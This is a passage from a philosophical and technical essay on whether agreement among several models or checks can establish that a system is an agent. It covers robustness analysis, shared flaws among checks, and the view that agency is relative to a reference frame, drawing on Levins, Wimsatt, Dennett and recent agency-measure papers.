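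Other results favour the shared-data explanation, since training data affected the representations more than architecture did. One model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the models trained on materials, including one whose design was very similar to its own. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested materials models on unfamiliar molecules, the representations became more alike by global measures, but they contained less information and the energy predictions got worse. High similarity can therefore mean that the networks have all lost the same details.

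None of these experiments compares networks that learned about the same system at different scales. A gas would be a good test. Researchers could train one network on the motions of individual molecules and another on pressure readings from the whole container, then check whether the first network's representation contains the temperature that the second one uses. The two networks would have no training data in common. Because a gas is an unusually favourable system, the test would then need repeating on something less uniform, such as a flock of birds or a city's traffic.

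## What agreement among models can show

If several measures of agency give the same result for a system, the result may be right, or the measures may share an assumption that makes them all wrong, just as two networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Philosophers of science call the attempt to learn from agreement among models *robustness analysis*. They disagree about whether it supports claims about the world or only about the models.

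### Independent lies

Richard Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed out that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred equations that nobody could solve. Biologists therefore use simplified models, all false in some respect, and often can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that the shared result is less likely to come from any one model's simplifications.

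In one of Levins's examples, three models all lead to the conclusion that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. The first model has a few distinct environments and the second has a continuous range. Both ignore genetics, so Levins added a third with one gene in two variants.

Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement. Two standard models imply that species able to multiply faster have smaller average populations. But both models have an unintended effect: a higher growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it exceeds what the environment can support. Adding outside predation to the simpler model can reverse the result. Suppose the environment supports 1,000 animals and predators remove them at a rate of 0.1. The population then settles at 500 if its growth rate is 0.2, and at 800 if its growth rate is 0.5.

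### Robustness as a sign of reality

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) turned Levins's advice into a general criterion for what is real. We trust that a table is there because its edges are in the same place whether we look at them or touch them, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. If each of m independent methods has a probability p of being wrong, the probability that all of them are wrong is p^m, so three methods that are each wrong one time in ten are all wrong only one time in a thousand.

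The formula depends on independence, which Wimsatt warned that scientists often assume without good evidence. The main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all implied that it rarely matters. Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

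Wade found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction have a much larger effect. Both supporters and sceptics of group selection built these models, so a shared wish to reach that conclusion doesn't explain their agreement. Wimsatt attributes it to a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

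### What if every model is false?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's method in 1993. If a theorist knows that at least one model in a set is true, they can know that anything that follows from all the models is true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, a shared result could still be false. Theorists turn to robustness analysis because all their models are idealised, so they lack the knowledge that would guarantee a shared result.

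Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, replies by separating the method into four steps:

1. Examine a varied set of models and look for a result they have in common.
2. Find the structure that the models share and that produces the result.
3. Interpret the mathematics as a claim about real things, of the form "other things being equal, if a system has this structure, it will show this result".
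4. Change the conditions to find out what breaks the link.

Weisberg's example is a pesticide that kills both predators and their prey. In the simplest model of the two populations, the ratio of predators to prey averages rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn food into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so prey become more numerous relative to predators. The simple model also predicts endless regular cycles, but these disappear when the modeler limits how many prey the environment can support. The effect of the pesticide remains after that change, and also after adding a limit on how much each predator can eat.

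Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument holds for arbitrary sets of models, but says that robustness analysis is only a way to discover the conditional claim. Confidence in that claim comes from earlier success in describing populations with this kind of mathematics. Scientists still have to establish, ideally by observation, whether a particular lake or field has the required structure. Levins had similarly replied that scientists rely on observation when they choose the shared assumption and again when they test its predictions.

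With this defence, the method has a more modest aim. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova conclude in *Buyer beware* (2011) that robustness analysis is better at discovering hypotheses than at confirming them. Odenbaugh's *Robustness Redux* adds a dilemma about replacing a doubtful assumption. If the replacement is true, the modeler could have used it alone, and if it is another idealisation, the model is still false. For example, a modeler can replace a fixed error rate for the mouse with a rule that makes serious errors rarer, but real mice probably follow neither.

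### Ruling out a rival explanation

Replacing one false assumption with another can still help if the second is false in a different way, because it can show that the result did not depend on the first. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* generalizes this idea: a new check counts when it could rule out an explanation of the earlier agreement that the previous checks did not.

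The main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The cause might have been a sexual drive in pollen, so Brown tested other organic material. It moved too, but the cause might still have been a vital force in living matter. Brown then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Later experiments changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin concluded that the cause must lie in movements within the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

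These experiments were far from independent, since two that differ only in the particles could both mislead because of the same lamp or the same water. Schupbach therefore rejects independence as a general requirement. Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that using different materials, assumptions or theories does not guarantee that several lines of evidence will give stronger support together. The difference between pollen and powdered stone mattered because it distinguished between two explanations that scientists took seriously.

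Ruling out a rival explanation raises confidence more when the rival was more plausible. Suppose a modeler gives a probability of 50% to "the mouse wants cheese", 30% to "the mouse turns towards the smell" and 20% to all other explanations. The experimenter seals the cheese in a clear box, and the mouse still goes to it. If this result rules out the smell explanation and fits the remaining explanations equally well, the probability that the mouse wants cheese rises to 50/70, or 71%. A hundred more trials with unsealed cheese would not have helped separate the first two explanations.

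### A shared flaw

Ignoring an error that several checks share overstates the evidence from their agreement. Suppose that each of five checks passes every agent and 30% of non-agents. If the checks are independent, a non-agent passes all five with probability 0.3^5, or 0.00243, so five passes multiply the odds that the system is an agent by 1/0.00243, or about 410.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the checks share a flaw that makes every non-agent pass, such as an error in common code. The probability that a non-agent passes all five becomes

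0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00243 = 0.102

and the factor falls to about 9.8. The table shows what happens as the number of checks grows.

| Checks passed | Factor if independent | Factor with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 37 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 410 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 169,000 | just under 10 |

However many checks share the same possible flaw, passing them all can raise the odds that a system is an agent at most tenfold, because a non-agent always has at least a 10% chance of doing so. If one system in a hundred is an agent, passing five checks raises the probability that a system is one from 1% to 81% if the checks are independent, but only to 9% if they share the possible flaw.

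A sixth check of the same kind raises the factor from 9.8 to 9.9, while one that is no better than the others, except that the flaw cannot affect it, raises it to about 33. In Schupbach's terms, only this second kind of check could rule out the flaw as an explanation for why the earlier checks passed.

It may be even better to run the original five checks on a system known not to be an agent. If it fails any of them, the flaw is absent and the factor for the first system returns to 410. If it passes all five, the probability of the flaw rises from 10% to 98%, and the first system's five passes become almost worthless as evidence. One negative control is enough here only because the imagined flaw affects every non-agent. If the flaw affected only devices that follow simple rules, the control would have to be such a device.

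### What agency measures have in common

Several of the agency measures resemble the group-selection models. Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues, and Xu and Rivera all treat pursuing a goal as choosing actions that maximise utility or reward, sometimes with errors. Kenton and colleagues assume optimal choice when they prove that their method works. In all four, the modeler chooses the boundary of the system. Their experiments and examples mostly use toy worlds, such as a grid with balloons, a grid with a cliff or a simulated taxi.

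Varying the prior over agents and devices does not test the assumption that a real animal maximises something. Wimsatt discusses Herbert Simon's alternative, in which a decision-maker with limited time and knowledge accepts an option that is good enough. A mouse that chooses this way might take the first reasonably large piece of cheese. Any measure that assumes the mouse is looking for the largest piece would rate it as careless. Several measures could agree on that rating because they share the assumption.

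All the measures might do well on grids because a few squares and four possible moves make goals easy to find. A larger grid would test the effect of size, but not the effect of having someone else divide the world into squares and moves for the modeler. A recording of a real mouse would test that second effect as well, because the modeler would have to decide what counts as a move.

One useful check that doesn't need a utility function would be to feed the mouse until it is full and see whether it still goes to the cheese. It should lose interest if it goes there to eat, but not if it only turns towards the smell. The test isn't decisive, because hunger might also change how strongly the mouse responds to smells, but it could fail for different reasons than the formulas do.

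### Three conclusions to keep apart

At a minimum, agreement among models can show that a result is not an artefact of the choice the modeler varied. Sensitivity analyses and multiverse analyses can support this for the options they try, and an invariance proof can establish it for a whole class of options. But the proof that MEG does not depend on the units of a utility function, for example, does not show whether it depends on where the modeler draws the boundary.

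The stronger conclusion that the system really has the property needs more support than agreement among models. Harris (2025) points out in *Robustness Reexamined* that such agreement is a fact about the models. Explaining it by a fact about the world also requires assuming that the models are suited to detecting that fact. Evidence for this assumption has to come from negative and positive controls, interventions such as moving the cheese, and methods with different weaknesses.

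Harris compares the models to possible witnesses to a murder. If everyone in a room has agreed beforehand to give the same name, the detective learns nothing by asking a second person. Some sensitivity analyses are like this. When the triangle switched balloons, no weighting of the four permanent goals could change the verdict that it was a device, so getting the same verdict under every weighting was no further evidence for it.

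A detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not which one. If everyone in the room independently names the same suspect, their agreement is good evidence, because the witness must be among them. This is Orzack and Sober's favourable case, in which at least one model is true. For agency measures, the same inference would require some reason to think that at least one of the measures suits the system. Adding more measures helps only if they cover more of the plausible possibilities.

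Harris also argues that Schupbach's account can't cover models with incompatible assumptions, because either at most one of them can be reliable for the right reasons, or their differences don't matter and they were bound to agree. Harris thinks a modeler who doesn't know which is true faces the same problem. This seems hasty, because a modeler can give some probability to the hypothesis that the verdict depends on the fixed error rate and some to the hypothesis that it doesn't. Getting the same verdict from a model with a different error rule then favours the second hypothesis, as Schupbach's account requires.

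Agreement among versions of one formula can't support the most ambitious conclusion, that the definition captures the concept of agency. Even with a good set of requirements, several definitions may meet them all. Levins wanted a number for the breadth of a species' niche, the range of resources or habitats it uses. A species that uses N resources equally should score N, and merging two equally broad populations that don't overlap should double the score. The exponential of the entropy of the resource shares meets both requirements, and so does 1/Σp², where p is the share of each resource. For a species that uses two resources 80% and 20% of the time, the formulas give 1.65 and 1.47.

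The choice of formula can change a ranking. Among the fruit flies that Levins studied in Puerto Rico, *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader niche than one of the unnamed species by the entropy formula (14.4 to 13.9), but a narrower one by the other formula (10.5 to 12.0). Levins did not call either measure the true one. He recommended reporting both and eventually choosing between them based on convenience, new requirements and how well they predict biological facts.

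Psychologists have a more demanding test, which Wimsatt takes from Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. Different measures of the same trait should agree with one another, and they should agree less well with measures of anything else. Suppose two agency scores correlate at 0.8 across many systems, but each correlates at 0.9 with the number of moves in the record. Among records of equal length, the correlation between the scores would be about −0.05, so their agreement would be entirely due to length. It also makes sense to compare agency scores with measures of competence, since a skilled agent and a clumsy one may want the same thing equally.

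Even this test uses examples that somebody chose with the concept in mind. *Carving joints into nature* (Dubova and Goldstone, 2023) describes how concepts influence the evidence that scientists later use to assess them. Researchers measure features more accurately when a concept makes them important, and often neglect observations that don't fit. If they think of agency as heading for a target, they will build worlds with targets, and measures of target-seeking will do well there. A fairer test would include cases chosen by people with other ideas of agency, and would check whether the score predicts anything beyond the behaviour used to calculate it.

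### When checks disagree

Stegenga objects instead that methods often conflict. According to *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022), he considers robustness "worse than useless" in such cases because different kinds of evidence cannot be combined coherently. The paper disputes this with lessons from clinical research.

In principle, a modeler who knows the error rates can combine conflicting checks. Suppose 95% of agents and 30% of non-agents pass each of five independent checks. Each pass multiplies the odds that a system is an agent by 3.2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.07. Four passes and one failure therefore multiply the odds by about 7, while five passes multiply them by about 320. But nobody knows these rates for agency measures, because people don't agree on which systems are agents. Stegenga's complaint is therefore stronger here than for a medical test whose diagnoses can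 be reliably confirmed.

Conflicting results can be useful even before anyone knows how to combine them. In *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) count discovering that a result is not robust as one of the method's benefits. Wimsatt explains that if two instruments give different readings of what should be one thing, either they are measuring different things or at least one of them is distorting it. Early electron microscopes showed a bag-like structure inside bacteria, which biologists named the mesosome. Schupbach recounts that it appeared only with some ways of preparing the sample, which showed that the preparation was creating it. By contrast, the two scores of the mouse with the unreliable nose differ because they measure different things.

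Requiring agreement can also hide something real. Wimsatt describes how engineers sharpened satellite pictures of Mars by combining many images, which strengthened whatever stayed in place and averaged out random noise. This also erased the moon Deimos, which was never in the same place twice. The engineers knew Deimos was there and could adjust the program to find it. Similarly, the triangle that changed balloons looked like an agent only when the modeler allowed goals to switch, so a modeler who accepted only verdicts shared by every hypothesis class would have missed it.

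## Whether agency exists only relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that two agency measures can disagree about a mouse without either being wrong, because whether a system is an agent depends on commitments that the properties of the system don't determine. They call a set of such commitments a *reference frame*. If they are right, a modeler can test how a verdict changes from frame to frame, but no check can produce a verdict that holds independently of any frame.

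### Four conditions and four choices

The argument uses a definition of agency that Abel and colleagues take largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. Under this definition, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. An observer must make a choice before applying each condition.

The observer must first decide where the agent's boundary lies. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, who uses it almost as part of their body when feeling their way through a dark room, but not when carrying it under one arm. Abel and colleagues claim that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, citing Jiang's results on boundaries and an essay by Anna Harutyunyan.

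The observer needs a set of causal variables to find the source of an action. A bird flaps its own wings, but when a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues rely on results from Kenton and colleagues about the choice of these variables.

Any behaviour fits some goal, so the observer also needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones. For example, a rock's behaviour fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The principle could be simplicity, maximum entropy or usefulness for prediction.

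Finally, the observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A mouse that always goes to the side that smells of cheese will switch sides when the cheese is moved, but it still follows the same rule. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Lotfi Zadeh pointed out in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Abel and colleagues showed in 2023 that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes the observer includes.

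One might object that moving the boundary only picks out a different system, since a mouse with its nose isn't the same thing as a mouse without it. Abel and colleagues answer that their conclusion doesn't rest on the boundary alone, because the other three conditions also depend on a choice.

### From some cases to every case

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and say they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Anyone who measures agency almost certainly has to choose a frame. A much stronger claim is that every system is an agent under some defensible frames and not under others. The claim about causal variables is only that two plausible sets of variables disagree in some cases, and the claim about adaptation covers only "many" systems.

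A person 180 cm tall may count as tall in one country and average in another, but someone 220 cm tall is tall in both. Similarly, even if a thermostat counts as an agent in one frame and not in another, a bird may count as an agent in both.

Adaptation is perhaps the best argument for the stronger claim. A bird that learns where to find food changes its habits, but an observer could describe its whole life as one fixed rule that maps everything it has sensed to its next movement. In a frame that counts only changes to that rule, the bird never adapts. This frame is consistent, but it can't distinguish a bird that learns from one that doesn't, so a biologist would have good reason to reject it.

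Abel and colleagues also call the commitments in a frame "arbitrary". This could mean that the definition of agency leaves the choice open, or that no choice is better than any other. Their examples support only the first reading. They also suggest that researchers might select frames by predictive or explanatory power, which makes sense only if some frames are better than others.

The claim about goals has the strongest formal support. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let an observer assign a system a goal and beliefs about its environment. This interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour is the best way to reach that goal, given those beliefs. Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial, such as one whose goal is met whatever the system does. Most have many, which McGregor and colleagues regard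 as a strength of the approach.

Even with this much freedom, some facts don't depend on the observer's choice of goal and beliefs. If tossing a coin is one of the best ways to reach a goal, then always going left and always going right must be just as good, so no goal makes coin-tossing the only best policy. This changes if the observer restricts which policies are possible. McGregor and colleagues use the example of an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver must leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, but tossing a coin at each exit succeeds one time in four. Among policies that use no memory, tossing a coin is the only best one.

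### Cheese or cheddar

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion without using frames. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's reasons is the granularity of goals. If a goal is a list of conditions, adding a condition gives a different goal. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse that goes for cheese may want that piece, any piece, or to stop being hungry. They doubt that anyone can tell such goals apart in general, and they consider precise definitions impractical outside toy examples.

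An experimenter can tell some of them apart. Imagine that half the trials use cheddar and half use brie. One mouse always goes to the cheese, and another always goes to the cheddar but moves at random when the cheese is brie. Their MEG scores are:

| Mouse | Goal of getting any cheese | Goal of getting cheddar |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to both cheeses | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Goes only to cheddar | 0.13 | 0.35 |

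"Any cheese" fits the first mouse better, and "cheddar" fits the second. If every trial used cheddar, all four scores would be 0.69. The mice would still differ in how they would respond to brie, but the record wouldn't show that difference.

The list of possible conditions is endless, so no finite experiment can specify a goal completely. But a thermometer has limited precision too, and it can still show that a room is not at 30°. Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions may have no answer, such as whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy the mouse. If so, the goal is vague in those cases, but other questions about it can still have clear answers.

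Their other reason concerns interacting agents. If two mice smell the same cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether the one that left is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy, so a diagram built for a single agent is not enough. Modelers can use game theory, but they must then decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

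Ignoring the rival can distort a score. A mouse that walks away from the cheese in one trial out of five scores 0.19 if the modeler treats it as alone. If it walks away exactly when a rival is watching, and the bluff works, a model that includes the rival can predict every move, and the mouse scores 0.69. The richer model is better here. The difficulty of computing it is a practical obstacle, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

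### Patterns worth betting on

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, seeks a position between the view that beliefs are definite things in the head and the view that they exist only for the observer. His simplest example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some random noise. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise has flipped nine dots, the sender can describe the bars and list the exceptions at about ten bits each, so the message takes little more than 90 bits. If each dot has a one-in-four chance of being flipped, an efficient code needs about 730 bits. At one in two, no code can average fewer than 900. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

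The mouse that gets the cheese eight times in ten passes this test. Recording its moves in 900 trials takes 900 bits, even for someone who already knows where the cheese was. Knowing its goal and error rate reduces this to about 650 bits. The saving equals the mouse's MEG of 0.19 nats per trial, converted to bits and summed over the 900 trials.

The same data can contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for frequent errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer errors. Both get rich, and which pattern is preferable depends on how much errors cost and how much calculation each pattern requires. Jones and Brown might also attribute different beliefs to a woman called Ella, and so disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster. If each wins some of these bets, and the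 wins show no regularity that would help either of them improve, Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about which beliefs are really Ella's.

Dennett considers an interpretation bad if the only way to defend it is to invent far-fetched beliefs after every failed prediction. Astrologers also see patterns, but nobody has become rich by betting on them. This is his answer to the philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. It counts against any suggestion that goals are merely projected onto a system, but it doesn't pick out a single frame. In a long record of a complicated system, countless odd descriptions may each save a few bits, and Dennett's test counts all of them as real.

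### Relative quantities in physics

Velocity is also relative to a frame. A passenger walking forward through a train travelling at 100 km/h might move at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are objective, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other.

Physicists also look for quantities that are the same in every frame. In special relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about the time and the distance between two events, but a combination of the two is the same for everyone. If one observer finds that the events are 5 years and 3 light years apart, the combination is √(5² − 3²) = 4 years. Someone who travelled from one event to the other at constant velocity would measure 4 years and no distance, so the combination is again 4 years.

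Relativity to a frame therefore doesn't make agency subjective. Physicists have a rule for converting velocities between frames, but Abel and colleagues do not offer one for agency, so the comparison with velocity is incomplete.

An invariant of agency could be a verdict, a ranking or a conversion rule. Changing where the mouse's boundary is drawn can change a ranking even when a conversion rule still holds. One example compares the mouse whose nose is wrong one time in five with another that has a perfect nose but goes the wrong way one time in ten.

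| Mouse | MEG with the nose inside | MEG with the nose outside |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable nose, always follows it | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Perfect nose, goes the wrong way one time in ten | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The second mouse ranks higher if the nose is part of the mouse, and the first ranks higher if it isn't. But let s be the probability that a mouse reaches the cheese, and e the probability that its nose is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability that the mouse follows its nose is

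c = (s − e)/(1 − 2e)

This gives 1 for the first mouse and 0.9 for the second. The score depends only on s when the nose is inside the boundary and only on c when it is outside. Two observers who draw the boundary differently can therefore resolve their disagreement by converting each other's scores, once they know how reliable the nose is.

Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett calls this analogy flawed because rival interpretations can make different predictions, as Jones's and Brown's interpretations of Ella do. Davidson's analogy fits the two boundaries of the mouse, but not Dennett's case, where both frames predict well and no rule converts one into the other.

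### Attempts to formalise frames

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which cites both Abel and colleagues and Rajcic and Søgaard, studies how to convert between models at different levels of detail. The modeler specifies which detailed variables make up each coarse one, and how values and interventions translate. The coarse model is valid if intervening on the detailed model and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the coarse model. The paper proves that the one-agent model of an actor-critic system is valid in this sense, so a definite rule connects it to the two-agent model.

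They also prove that one verdict holds across levels. If none of the detailed parts behind a coarse variable ever changes its rule in response to changes elsewhere, the coarse variable can't be a "non-trivial" agent, meaning one whose policy changes with its circumstances. This requires that every coarse intervention have a detailed counterpart and that the translation not merge any of the inputs to which the variable responds. For example, if a heater switches on below 0° but the modeler records both −5° and 5° as "cold", the heater will switch on in a larger share of "cold" hours during a harsh winter, and its fixed rule will look like a changing policy.

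A coarse frame doesn't work just because the modeler chooses it. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on pollution levels, then tried to predict the effect of changes in the citizens' preferences by treating each country as a single agent. Under two voting systems, the errors were 95% and 89% smaller than those from predicting no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the errors were 9% larger. That failure is hard to interpret, since any single prediction of a random choice will often be wrong, but the two successes were not guaranteed.

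*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) specifies a frame more explicitly. The observer states what counts as outside the system, which coarse labels count as objects, how far ahead to look, and what policy maintains the system. Within that frame, an agent must be able to keep itself in a safe condition, remain stable as an object, and affect what is outside. The paper denies that this dependence on a frame is an "arbitrary observer effect" and limits its claims to comparisons under matched choices. An observer could compare two thermostats this way without deciding whether either is an agent in every frame.

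An agent's plasticity is how much its environment can influence it, and its empowerment is how much it can influence its environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proves that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. The paper also speculates that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. But by this equality, whenever a thermostat passes the test, so does the room it heats. The amounts of influence stay the same when an observer swaps the roles of agent and environment, but they don't show which side has a goal.

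Another way to avoid dependence on a frame would be to look inside the system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) favours explaining how a system initiates its own actions over starting from an observer's stance, though it accepts that researchers may disagree about which level of self-determination should be called "agency".

Arghal and colleagues accept the criticism of purely behavioural measures and also examined the internal activity of the language model they had tested in mazes. They trained probes to reconstruct the model's representation of each grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with a mistaken representation of the grid. Some of those matches would occur by chance, because two of the four moves often lead towards the goal.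 The reconstruction also depends on the probe, since on 11×11 grids a linear probe identified 39% of the squares correctly and a more flexible one 76%. In preliminary tests, editing the internal activity changed the model's choices only when every layer was edited at once. Internal evidence can separate poor knowledge from a missing goal, but it also depends on the modeler's choices.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather run realistic simulations of interacting agents and observe features such as persistence, without ascribing goals to anything. That avoids some assumptions, but someone still has to decide what counts as persistence.

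### Where the two sides part

Nobody in this debate denies that ascribing goals can help people predict behaviour, or that an agency score needs a frame. Once the frame is fixed, the score follows by calculation. Rajcic and Søgaard accept goal-directedness measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where they fit.

Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a good score describes only the relation between a system and a model, while Dennett holds that the model's success also reveals a pattern in the system. Dennett's view seems stronger here, because a fact about a relation can also be a fact about one of the things related. For example, dissolving in water involves a relation to water, but it is still a fact about salt that distinguishes it from chalk.

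Dennett's realism has a limit, however. He agrees that nothing deeper settles which of two frames is right when they predict equally well overall, disagree about particular cases and have no conversion rule between them. Nobody knows how common such cases are among animals or AI systems. Researchers could find out by trying to build conversion rules for real systems, as Jørgensen and colleagues did for the actor and critic.
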